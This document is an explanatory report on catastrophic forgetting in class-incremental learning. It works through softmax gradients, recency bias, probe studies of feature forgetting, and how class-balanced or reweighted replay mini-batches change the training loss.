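# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning and the use of class-balanced mini-batches

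## What is class-incremental learning, and what gets forgotten?

Class-incremental learning is a form of machine learning in which new classes arrive over time and one model must choose among all the classes seen so far, without being told which group of classes an input comes from. For example, a wildlife camera that learns to recognize foxes and badgers in spring, then deer and boar in autumn, should afterwards be able to tell a fox from a deer. When a neural network trains only on the later classes, its accuracy on the earlier ones drops sharply, sometimes to zero, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, in which the learner keeps a limited store of earlier examples, called its memory, and trains on some of them alongside the new ones. One popular form of replay uses class-balanced mini-batches, in which every class seen so far has the same expected share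 of each training batch.

### How a classifier trains

A neural classifier turns an input, say the pixels of an image, into a guess about its class in two stages. Most of the network computes a list of numbers, the features, written $\phi(x)$ for an input $x$. The output layer then combines the features into one raw score per class, the logit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Class-Incremental Learning*, give each class $k$ its own weight vector $w_k$, so that its logit is $z_k = w_k^\top \phi(x)$. A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

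$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other class, even if no other logit changes.

The usual measure of how wrong a classifier is during training is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is about 0.41 if the first of those three classes is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight in the network to reduce the loss, then moves the weight a small step that way. Using the full data set for every step would be slow, so each update uses the average loss over a small set of examples, called a mini-batch.

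Engineers shuffle training data because a mini-batch can represent the whole data set only if it resembles it. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, roughly 6,000 per digit. A random mini-batch of 128 images contains about thirteen of each digit, so the update depends on the model's errors across all ten. If the images are sorted by digit instead, the first 46 or so mini-batches contain only zeros, and the easiest way to lower the loss on them is to predict "zero" for every image.

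Read and Žliobaitė (2022) point out in *Learning from Data Streams* that a stream which delivers its items in random order no longer carries any trend over time. Losing that trend to shuffling matters little for a plain image classifier. In class-incremental learning, however, the whole data set can't be shuffled, because the later classes do not exist yet when training starts and most of the earlier examples are gone by the time the later ones arrive.

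### The addition experiment

The first clear measurements of catastrophic forgetting came from psychology. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add. French (1999) describes the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the problem's first decade. The network first trained on the seventeen "ones facts", 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it answered them all correctly. It then trained only on the seventeen "twos facts", 2+1 through 2+9 and 1+2 through 9+2. Within one to five learning trials, its score on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by fifteen trials the network answered none of the ones facts correctly.

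Forgetting in neural networks is called "catastrophic" because people forget more gradually. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. Researchers expected neural networks to forget some of what they had learned, but underestimated how much. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for new material would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old. The changes don't cancel out, because training on new examples alone moves the weights away from values that suited the old ones. The same network can learn both kinds of examples if they are interleaved, so the problem isn't that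 the network is too small.

Two cautions apply to the 1989 result. The first concerns the scoring. An answer counted as right only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its target, and French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg later tried a different yardstick, the time a network needs to relearn the old material. Often it relearned very quickly, so a score of zero did not always mean that nothing was left in the weights. (Later work found plenty of forgetting that was not shallow in this way.)

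The other caution comes from *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021), which objects that adding any two numbers is arguably one task. It proposes that a network able to learn the rule of addition, instead of particular sums, would benefit from the twos facts. This seems fair for arithmetic, but it helps less with foxes and deer, because no rule learned from the first animal lets the network predict what the second looks like.

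### The three requirements

McCloskey and Cohen's network learned new sums, not new categories. The standard statement of the problem with new categories comes from Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) in *iCaRL*, short for "incremental classifier and representation learning". They required three things of a class-incremental learner:

1. It can train on a stream in which examples of different classes occur at different times.
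2. At any time, it provides a competitive classifier for all the classes observed so far.
3. Its computing and memory needs stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly, as the number of classes rises.

The last requirement rules out the trivial solution of storing every example and retraining from scratch whenever a class arrives. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi say that companies often do roughly this and pay heavily for the computing.

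iCaRL itself met the third requirement by capping the total number of stored images and dividing the space equally among the classes. Under a cap of 2,000, ten classes get 200 images each and a hundred classes get 20. Since every class needs at least one image, a fixed cap can only ever serve a finite number of classes, as Rebuffi and colleagues concede.

"Very slowly" is open to interpretation. Some methods keep a fixed number of images per class, so the memory grows in proportion to the number of classes, which Zhou and colleagues consider unworkable for real systems. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) also lets the memory grow this way. After an initial phase of training, it freezes every weight, stores a few labelled examples of each class as the classes arrive, and classifies a new input by using all the stored examples as context. Freezing the weights prevents later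 updates from damaging earlier classes, but the memory keeps growing as new classes arrive.

Most studies divide the stream into a sequence of groups. Zhou and colleagues define group $b$ by a training set $D^b$ and a set of classes $Y_b$, with no class belonging to two groups. During step $b$, the learner has access only to $D^b$ and whatever it kept in memory. After step $b$, it is tested on every class in $Y_1 \cup \dots \cup Y_b$.

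### Ten digits, three different questions

Much confusion in this literature comes from experiments that look the same during training and differ only in the test. Split MNIST, a popular toy problem, divides the ten digits into five pairs. In the simplest version, the network trains on 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) shows that one such sequence can be used in three settings.

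Suppose the test image is a 9. In task-incremental learning, the network also receives a label saying that the image belongs to the last pair, so it only has to choose between 8 and 9. In domain-incremental learning, the network does not receive this label, but it does not need it, because it only has to classify the digit as odd or even, as it did for every earlier pair. In class-incremental learning, the network has to pick 9 out of all ten digits, eight of which never appeared alongside a 9 in training. What counts as a class therefore depends on the question. For example, 0 and 2 are the same class to an odd-or-even classifier but different classes to a ten-way one.

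The same paper tested one small network, with two hidden layers of 400 units, in all three settings. The differences between the rows are more useful than the accuracies themselves, which are from 2022 and don't show the best accuracy available now.

| Setting | Question at test time | One pair after another, no remedy | With replay, 100 stored images per digit | All digits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
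| Task-incremental | 8 or 9? | 84.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Odd or even? | 60.1% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten? | 19.9% | 88.8% | 98.2% |

A network that recognises nearly every image from the last pair of classes and gets everything else wrong scores just under 20%, so a score of 19.9% means the network had in effect forgotten the first four pairs. The same collapse occurred on harder images, even with pre-training. The researchers trained a network's early layers on pictures similar to those in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. They then froze those layers and taught the network the CIFAR-100 classes ten at a time. Without any method to reduce forgetting, it finished at 7.7% in the class-incremental setting, against 49.8% for a network that trained on all hundred classes together.

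How well a method works can depend heavily on the setting. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier material, reached 99.1% on the digits in the task-incremental setting but only 20.6% in the class-incremental one, barely better than training with no protection against forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that it fails because a network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, never practises telling 1 from 2, even if it remembers the earlier digits. Replay provides that practice by mixing old and new digits during training. It may not be the only solution, since some methods instead store a template of each class and compare each test image with all of them. One of these, iCaRL, uses the average features of its stored images as templates and scored 92.5%.

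High accuracy in the task-incremental setting, by contrast, proves little, because training a separate small network for each pair of classes scored 99.6%. This approach forgets nothing, since later training doesn't change the earlier networks. Even so, *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for running such experiments, still treats the three settings as standard.

### Two meanings of "instance-incremental"

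A stream can also bring new examples of classes the model already knows. This could be called instance-incremental learning, but two research communities use that term for different things.

In data-stream research, "instance-incremental" describes the size of an update. Read and Žliobaitė define instance-incremental learning as updating the model with at most one example per time step, whereas an update in batch-incremental learning may use several. *River* (2020), a Python library for streaming data, has a separate command for each, `learn_one` and `learn_many`. The definition doesn't restrict which classes the examples come from, so all of the classes could be new.

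Continual-learning researchers use "instance-incremental learning" to describe what the new data contains. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define it as the case where all training examples belong to the same task and arrive in batches rather than one at a time. *Continual Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) similarly distinguishes "new instances" from "new concepts". It pairs new instances with domain-incremental learning because the examples may come from changed conditions, whereas Wang and colleagues list the two settings separately.

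From here on, this report uses "instance-incremental learning" in the second sense, where the classes stay the same and new examples of them arrive. It calls the one-at-a-time setting "single-example learning," though many papers call it "streaming learning." In *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* (2018), the learner receives batches of one, makes a single pass through the data, and may be tested at any moment. "Online learning" is a looser term that usually means a single pass with batches allowed.

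Single-example learning can be combined with either kind of novelty. Banerjee, Verma and colleagues (2021) combine it with new classes in *Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning*, feeding the model one image at a time and testing it on every class so far. With replay, a learner might receive one new image, add nine from memory and update on all ten. Read and Žliobaitė would classify this as a batch-incremental method, but it still counts as single-example learning because the name refers to how many new examples arrive from the stream at a time.

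### Replay, final accuracy and forgetting

Replay leaves the training procedure alone and changes what goes into it. Plain sequential training minimises the loss on the current group $D^b$. With replay, the learner minimises the loss on that group and the memory $\mathcal{M}$ together:

$$L = \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D^b \cup \mathcal{M}} -\log p_y(x)$$

This formula alone does not give the classes equal weight. When the last pair of digits arrives, $D^b$ holds about 12,000 images of two new digits, and a memory with 100 images per digit holds 800 images of the eight old ones. A random mini-batch of 128 from the combined pool contains, on average, 60 images of each new digit and one of each old digit. A class-balanced mini-batch would contain about 13 images of each digit.

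To score the outcome, let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on test images from group $j$ after the model has trained on group $k$. If there are $T$ groups, the final average accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

and the forgetting of an earlier group is the drop from its best past accuracy to its final one:

$$f_j = \max_{j \le i < T} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}$$

Wang and colleagues average $f_j$ over all groups except the last to get a single forgetting score. Neither this score nor the final average accuracy is enough alone. A network that scores 60% on every pair of digits right after learning it, and still scores 60% at the end, has forgotten nothing. Another network starts at 95% on each of five pairs and drops to 80% on the first four, so its forgetting score is 15 points. Most people would still prefer the second network because its final average accuracy is 83%.

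Forgetting scores also need careful interpretation in the class-incremental setting because the test gets harder as classes are added. The network chooses between two digits after the first pair and among ten after the fifth, so some of the drop in accuracy would occur even if it had forgotten nothing. This effect is small on digits but large on CIFAR-100. With all the classes trained together, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured 78.8% accuracy when the network had to choose within a known group of ten classes and 49.8% when it had to choose among all hundred.

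## Why does training on one class at a time erase the others?

Training on one class at a time erases the others in two ways. Each new example lowers the output layer's scores for every other class and changes the features used to compute those scores. The first effect follows from the loss function. Researchers have measured the second in experiments, but they still disagree about how much of the old knowledge it destroys.

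### How one example moves every logit

For an example of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit of any class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} - y_c = p_c - y_c$$

where $y_c$ is 1 if $c$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves against the gradient. For the correct class the gradient is $p_c - 1$, which is negative, so its logit rises. For every other class the gradient is simply $p_c$, which is positive, so its logit falls. The classes that the network finds most plausible fall furthest. The gradients sum to zero, so the other classes together lose exactly what the correct class gains.

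The simplest classifier that shows this has no features, only one adjustable bias per class, which serves as the logit. Suppose there are three classes, all biases start at 0, and the step size is 0.5. Each class then starts with a probability of 1/3. Training on one example of class 3 gives gradients of 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, which change the biases to −0.17, −0.17 and 0.33. After softmax, the probabilities are about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 fell even though the example carried no information about how to tell those two classes apart.

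The table continues the calculation for two streams. One contains only class 3, and the other rotates through classes 3, 1 and 2.

| Examples so far | Only class 3: probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | Rotating: probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.45 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.24, 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.36, 0.31 |
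| 5 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.74 | 0.40, 0.26, 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.86 | 0.28, 0.31, 0.41 |

In the first stream, the probability of class 3 climbs towards 1. In the second, the probabilities settle into a repeating cycle of about 0.40 for the class just seen, 0.33 for the one before it and 0.28 for the one due next. Unlike this rotation, a shuffled stream sometimes repeats a class several times in a row, but the updates to each logit still roughly cancel over time. If class $c$ makes up a share $q_c$ of the stream, the average gradient on its logit is $p_c - q_c$, which reaches zero once the probability matches the share. A class that has stopped appearing has a share of zero, so its logit keeps falling as long as its probability is above zero. This produces recency bias, the tendency of a sequentially trained classifier to predict recently seen classes.

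### Order matters more than batch size

Both streams in the table use one example per update, so batch size cannot explain why their results differ so much. A larger batch would not help the first stream, because in a model with only biases, every class 3 example produces the same gradient, and averaging 128 of them gives that gradient again. Larger batches help only if they contain several classes, which is the reason for balancing them.

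Updating on one example at a time adds noise. When three equally common classes have equal probabilities, the gradient on any one logit averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.47. Averaging over 128 randomly drawn examples cuts that to about 0.04. A smaller step size also reduces the noise. With a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the ripple in the rotating stream narrows to 0.328–0.339. In the stream of class 3 alone, the smaller step only delays the outcome, from about ten examples to about a hundred.

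Experiments on single-example learning isolate the effect of order by changing nothing else. *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* uses four orders for its video data: fully shuffled, sorted by class but shuffled within each class, in video order, and in video order within each class. It notes that every order except the fully shuffled one causes catastrophic forgetting in conventional networks.

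A learner can also take single examples from a class-ordered stream without forgetting catastrophically, if training on new classes cannot lower the scores of old ones. In *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Hayes and Kanan (2019) froze a network's features after training on the first 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then kept a running average of the features for each class and compared new images with those averages. An example of a new class leaves the old classes' averages unchanged, though it can alter a shared estimate of how the features vary, which causes gradual forgetting at most. The method had a better final accuracy than iCaRL, another system that is now old, which could loop over each group of new images many times.

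### From biases to a full output layer

A real output layer has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class, and the gradient for that vector is $(p_c - y_c)\,\phi(x)$. After one update with step size $\eta$ on a new image $x$, the logit of class $c$ on some other image $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta z_c(x') = -\eta\,\big(p_c(x) - y_c\big)\;\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$$

if the features themselves stay fixed. The last factor measures how much the two images have in common as far as the network is concerned. Suppose the wildlife camera is learning deer and $x'$ is an old photo of a fox. If the two photos share features, the update lowers the fox logit on the fox photo and raises the deer logit on it. Many image networks produce only non-negative features, so the overlap is never negative and seldom exactly zero.

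If this push causes much of the forgetting, removing it should help. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in a survey also titled *Class-incremental learning*, compared two versions of the loss for a learner with no stored examples. One version applies softmax to all the classes seen so far. The other applies it only to the classes in the current group, so it doesn't push the old logits, and it led to significantly less forgetting.

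Keeping the old and new logits from competing during training does not solve the problem, because nothing then puts them on a common scale, and the test requires choosing between them. The survey's confusion matrices, which count how often a model mistakes each class for each other class, show that after plain sequential training on CIFAR-100, the network strongly tended to assign images from earlier groups to the last group's classes. With 2,000 stored images, this tendency was clearly weaker.

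### Changes in the shared features

So far the features have stayed fixed, but in ordinary training they change too. The gradient that reaches them from the output layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi(x)} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c$$

Training therefore moves the features of a deer photo towards the deer weight vector and away from the others. It does this by changing the network's earlier layers, which also process fox photos, so the features of fox photos shift too. Because the training data contains no foxes, the loss does not measure this shift, and training does not adjust the fox weight vector to match it.

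Researchers often use the task-incremental setting, where each group of classes has its own output layer, to isolate the forgetting caused by changes in the shared features. The old output layer receives no gradient from the new classes, so training on them can lower accuracy on the old classes only by changing the features. These experiments understate how much a class-incremental learner forgets because they leave out the competition between old and new logits.

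Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used this setting to find out which layers are responsible. They split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into two groups of five. Three kinds of image network trained on the first group and then on the second. The researchers then ran several tests:

- They measured how similar each layer's activations on the same images were before and after the second group. The layers near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a great deal.
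- They froze the lowest layers during training on the second group. Accuracy on that group hardly suffered, so the network had little need to change those layers.
- After training on the second group, they restored some layers to their earlier weights. Restoring the highest layers brought back much of the accuracy on the first group. Restoring the lowest ones did far less.

The new output layer starts with random weights, so it sends poorly directed gradients into the shared layers. In a further test, training only this layer for up to five passes through the data before updating the rest of the network too reduced forgetting in all three networks, with little loss of performance on the second group.

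In a small experiment, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026, *Putting a Face to Forgetting*) trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. As new classes arrived, the earlier layers represented the important features of old classes more distinctly, while the last layer represented them less distinctly. The researchers call this result tentative, but it suggests that the damage is near the output.

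### Lost information or a misaligned output layer?

Accuracy on the old classes can drop because the features have lost information about those classes or because the output layer no longer matches the features. For example, if training only shuffled the order of the features, the old output layer would fail even though no information had been lost. To tell which has happened, researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its features using labelled examples of the old classes. If the probe does well, the features still contain the information.

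In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) repeated the two-group CIFAR-10 experiment and trained a probe on each block of layers. After training on the second group, the network's own accuracy on the first group had fallen from about 85% to 64%. The table gives the probe results for their ResNet, a standard type of image network. The last column repeats the similarity scores of Ramasesh and colleagues, where 1 means the block's activations had the same structure before and after that training.

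| Block, from input to output | Probe before second group | Probe after | Change in points | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |

The last block's activations had changed greatly, but a probe on them lost less than six points. So only about a quarter of the 22-point drop came from information that a linear classifier could no longer find. The rest came from an output layer that no longer matched the features. The similarity score makes the loss look larger because it ignores rotations but is lowered by other linear changes that a new output layer could undo, such as stretching the features in one direction.

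The gap between output accuracy and probe accuracy is wider in longer sequences. On CIFAR-100 split into ten groups, Davari and colleagues saw output accuracy on the first group fall from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide barely changed its output accuracy (21.2%) but raised probe accuracy to 70.5%, so measuring only output accuracy would have hidden the effect of width on forgetting.

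Probe accuracy is limited evidence of what a network remembers, because a probe trains on the old data, which a learner without a memory no longer has. It measures what could be recovered rather than what the network can still do. Some of that accuracy may also come from features that the network learned from the new classes and that happen to suit the old ones, which could explain the slight gains in blocks 0 and 1. But generic features are unlikely to account for most of it. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all the internal activations of a ResNet that had forgotten, it reached 75.9%, close to the 77.1% the network scored before forgetting. The same procedure on an untrained network reached only 42.0%.

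Two studies from 2026 examine individual features instead of whole layers and reach rather different conclusions. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet on two groups of CIFAR-10 classes without any protection against forgetting, and its accuracy on the first group fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. They then fitted a single linear map from the features after training on the second group back to the features before it. With this correction, classifiers trained on the old features regained most, but not all, of their accuracy. A simple nonlinear map did not do significantly better.

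The researchers also broke the activations down into thousands of finer patterns and found that none had disappeared entirely. Their test was lenient, since a pattern counted as lost only if a classifier could not predict it at all. On a sequence of ten groups, the linear map recovered somewhat less as more groups arrived.

Masip and colleagues describe each feature as a vector in the space of a layer's activations. Training on new classes can rotate the vector, so that later layers decode it incorrectly or fail to separate it from another feature, or shorten it, which weakens its signal. In their vision transformer, they rebuilt the classifier for each old pair of classes from the new directions of that pair's most important features. This should have restored accuracy if incorrect decoding had been the main problem, but it did so only for the first pair, which suggests that weakened signals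 were the main cause.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Filus and colleagues fitted their map to old data, and a fitted map can amplify a faint signal. The rebuilt classifier used fixed weights, so it could not. A faded feature may therefore be usable only if old examples are available to recover it.

These experiments are all task-incremental. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) also measured both kinds of forgetting in the class-incremental setting. "Shallow" forgetting is the drop in the network's own accuracy on old classes, and "deep" forgetting is the drop in a probe's accuracy. In one experiment, they split CIFAR-100 into four groups, replayed 5% of the old images, and reduced the features to ten numbers, which is very few for a hundred classes.

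| Setting | Shallow forgetting, in points | Deep forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |

The network's accuracy fell only slightly more than the probe's when the network was given the group, but twice as much as the probe's when it chose among all the classes. This fits the idea that competition between old and new logits greatly reduces accuracy, on top of the effect of the change in features. However, part of the 52.3 points only reflects that choosing among all the classes is harder.

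The same researchers also tracked where the features of old classes go when there is no replay. The average features of the current classes span a small set of directions, and the output layer learns to rely on these. Soon after training on a new group began, the features of old classes had almost no component in those directions, just like the features of classes the network had never seen. What remained lay in other directions, where it slowly shrinks because of weight decay, which reduces all the weights slightly at every update. According to their theory, the average features in these directions are multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With their settings of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, halving takes about 69,000 updates, or more than four groups' worth of training in their main CIFAR-100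 experiments. This helps explain why a probe can still find an old class long after the network has stopped predicting it.

### Similar classes and dissimilar classes

Forgetting should be worst when the new classes partly resemble the old ones. Ramasesh and colleagues made the role of feature overlap precise with a model that freezes the features after training on the first group of classes and trains only the output weights on the second. The logits on an old image $x$ then change in proportion to its feature overlap $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ with each new training image $x'$, weighted by the error on that image. With no overlap, the old logits don't change. Complete overlap can also be harmless, because if the second group is identical to the first, the network just continues its original training.

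To test this, they blended the training images of a second, dissimilar group with those of the first in varying proportions, and blended the labels to match. Forgetting was indeed worst at intermediate proportions.

How similar two classes are to a network depends on what it has learned to distinguish. In one experiment, a network first learned to tell two man-made objects apart and then learned another pair of classes. It forgot less if the second pair were also objects than if they were animals. In another experiment, a network first learned two animals and two objects together. Training it on a new pair of objects then did more damage to the old objects than to the old animals. The results differ because only the second network had been forced to represent animals and objects differently. The first network did not represent animals differently enough from objects to prevent the forgetting.

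Masip and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of individual features. In their simplified model, a feature that the new classes never activate receives no gradient, so it changes only if weight decay shrinks it. The most vulnerable features are those that the new classes activate strongly but use for the opposite purpose. Features that are active but irrelevant to the new classes also degrade, because training does not reward keeping them distinct.

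Training on data very similar to the old data causes little forgetting only when the labels agree as well as the images. This condition mostly fails in class-incremental learning, because a new class by definition has a new label. If the wildlife camera's model is trained on foxes first and jackals later, it will initially give many jackal photos a high probability of being foxes. The gradient on the fox logit equals that probability, so training on those photos pushes the logit down strongly. Because the two animals share many features, the fox logit also drops on photos of foxes. By this reasoning, training on jackals should cause more forgetting of foxes than training on deer.

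Similarity between old and new classes is still a poor guide to which classes will be forgotten most over a longer sequence. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, tested a measure based on the logits that old classes receive on new images before the model trains on those images. It predicted the ranking of the most forgotten classes moderately well when the second group of classes arrived, but by the third group its average rank correlation on one image dataset was only 0.25.

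## What does a class-balanced mini-batch change?

A class-balanced mini-batch changes the loss that the network minimises. It gives every class equal weight, old or new, whereas ordinary batches from a class-ordered stream train the network to do well on the newest classes. The drawback is that examples of old classes leave less room in the batch for examples of new ones.

### One update, step by step

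Suppose the wildlife camera already knows nine species, keeps photos of each in its memory, and now receives one labelled photo of a tenth species, a lynx. A learner with a batch size of ten could handle the photo like this:

1. The storage rule decides whether the lynx photo enters the memory and, if the memory is full, which photo leaves.
2. The learner draws one stored photo at random from each of the nine other species.
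3. It joins these nine photos to the new one.
4. It averages the cross-entropy loss over all ten photos and moves the weights one step.

If the next hundred photos all show lynxes, the learner repeats the procedure with fresh draws each time, so lynxes still make up only a tenth of each batch.

The usual form of replay differs in the second step. *TypiCore* (2026), which applies replay to time series, draws from the memory at random without looking at the class. It joins these examples, $B_{\mathcal{M}}$, to a batch of new ones, $B_{\text{new}}$, and gives the two parts adjustable weights:

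$$L = \lambda\, L(B_{\mathcal{M}}) + (1-\lambda)\, L(B_{\text{new}})$$

Random draws from the memory give the old classes equal weight only if the memory holds the same number of examples of each. If it does, $\lambda$ alone sets the weight of the old classes relative to the new ones. With nine old species and one new one, $\lambda = 0.9$ gives each species a tenth of the weight in the loss.

A batch can hold one photo of each species only if it has at least as many places as there are species. With a hundred species and ten places, the arriving photo fills a tenth of the batch, ten times its species' fair share. Batches this small are common when the learner may pass through the data only once, and *LibContinual* gives ten as an example batch size for its strict single-pass setting. The learner could correct the imbalance by giving the arriving photo 0.1 times its normal weight and each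 of the nine stored photos 1.1 times theirs. Or it could put the arriving photo in the memory and draw the whole batch from there, but then most arriving photos would have no immediate effect on the network.

### The average per-class loss

Let $L_c(\theta)$ be the average loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on the available examples of class $c$, and suppose there are $C$ classes. The average per-class loss is

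$$R_{\text{bal}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} L_c(\theta)$$

To fill a place in the batch, the learner picks a class with probability $1/C$ and then picks one of that class's examples at random. The expected gradient $g$ from that place is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\,\nabla L_c(\theta) = \nabla R_{\text{bal}}(\theta)$$

Averaging over the batch doesn't change the expectation, so each update is a noisy step down the average per-class loss, even if 99% of the arriving examples belong to one class. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) proves this as a lemma for a system where several devices learn new classes and replay compressed memories of old ones.

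The classifier with only biases gives the same result. Its average gradient on a class's logit was $p_c - q_c$, the class's predicted probability minus its share of the stream. Balanced batches set every share to $1/C$, so a network that could not distinguish the classes would converge to equal probabilities instead of giving the most recent class the highest probability.

Balancing the mini-batch corrects how much each class counts, but the expectation still covers only the examples that the learner has kept. If the camera has kept twenty fox photos, all taken at night, then $L_{\text{fox}}$ is the loss on those twenty photos, and drawing them more often won't teach the network what a fox looks like at noon.

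The right training target depends on how people will use the classifier. The average per-class loss suits standard image benchmarks, which test every class equally often. *Balanced Destruction-Reconstruction Dynamics for Memory-replay Class Incremental Learning* (2023) targets the corresponding test measure, the balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates. But if nine in ten animals that pass the camera are foxes, a classifier trained on the average per-class loss may label fewer photos correctly than one that favours "fox" for unclear photos.

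### Sampling or reweighting

Instead of changing which examples enter the batch, the learner can change how much each one counts. If class $c$ fills a share $q_c$ of the batch on average, multiplying the loss of its examples by $1/(C q_c)$ gives

$$\sum_{c} q_c \cdot \frac{1}{C q_c}\,\nabla L_c(\theta) = \nabla R_{\text{bal}}(\theta)$$

which is the same expected gradient as before. *Gradient Reweighting* (2024) takes this route for streams in which even classes that arrive together can differ greatly in size.

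The two methods differ in noise. For the last pair of digits in Split MNIST, a random batch of 128 from the new data and the memory held about 60 images of each new digit and one of each old digit. The weights would be 0.21 for a new image and 12.8 for an old one, so on average every digit would count as much as about thirteen unweighted images. But an old digit's contribution would come from about one image, and by chance about 37% of batches contain no image of that digit. A balanced batch of the same size would contain about thirteen different images of it.

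To put a number on this, let $G_c$ be the average squared length of the gradient from one example of class $c$. If the learner fills the places independently, the average squared length of one weighted gradient is

$$\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_c \frac{G_c}{q_c}$$

The variance is the difference between this quantity and the squared length of the mean gradient, divided by the batch size. Balanced sampling and reweighting have the same mean gradient, so at a given batch size their variances differ only because this quantity differs. If every class has the same $G_c = G$, the quantity is $G$ for balanced sampling and about $10.3\,G$ for the reweighted digits. The reweighted batch would then have to be at least ten times as large to have the same variance.

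However, the sum is smallest when $q_c$ is proportional to $\sqrt{G_c}$, so equal shares give the least noise only when $G_c$ is the same for every class. A class with larger gradients should get more places in the mini-batch and a smaller weight on each example. A newly added class may well have larger gradients, since the network misclassifies most of its images but already fits the stored ones.

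Neither balanced sampling nor reweighting helps a class with no stored examples, because there is nothing to draw or reweight. In the formal description of a replay batch by Tamajo and colleagues, a past class with no draws contributes nothing to that step. It can return in a later batch if the memory still holds examples of it. Otherwise its loss is permanently gone from the average, while training on the other classes still pushes its logit down. Only the storage rule can prevent this, by keeping examples of every class.

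### A hundred classes and 64 places

Balancing gets harder as the number of classes grows. Suppose a learner knows 98 classes, two more arrive, and each batch has 64 places. The memory holds 20 images of each old class, and each new class comes with 500 images, as in CIFAR-100. The table compares three ways to fill the batch. The last column shows how many updates it takes for a new class to fill 500 places, one for each of its images.

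| Contents of the batch | Examples per new class | Examples per old class | Ratio | Updates to fill 500 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half new, half old | 16 | 0.33 | 49 | 31 |
| Random draw from new and stored images together | 10.8 | 0.43 | 25 | 46 |
| Equal class shares | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 781 |

A mini-batch of half new and half old images balances the two groups but not the classes within them. Here it favors the new classes even more than a random draw would, because the memory's 1,960 images outnumber the 1,000 new ones. A network that could not tell the classes apart would learn to give each new class a probability of 25% and each old class about 0.5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.9 between their logits.

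With equal shares, each class gets 0.64 examples per batch, which can only be an average. A batch of 64 cannot contain all hundred classes, and if the learner draws the classes independently, a typical batch contains about 47 of them. About 27% of batches contain neither new class. Balance can therefore hold only across several batches. Over 25 batches, every class gets 16 examples on average, which is what each new class gets from a single half-and-half batch. (How evenly to space these appearances is a separate choice.)

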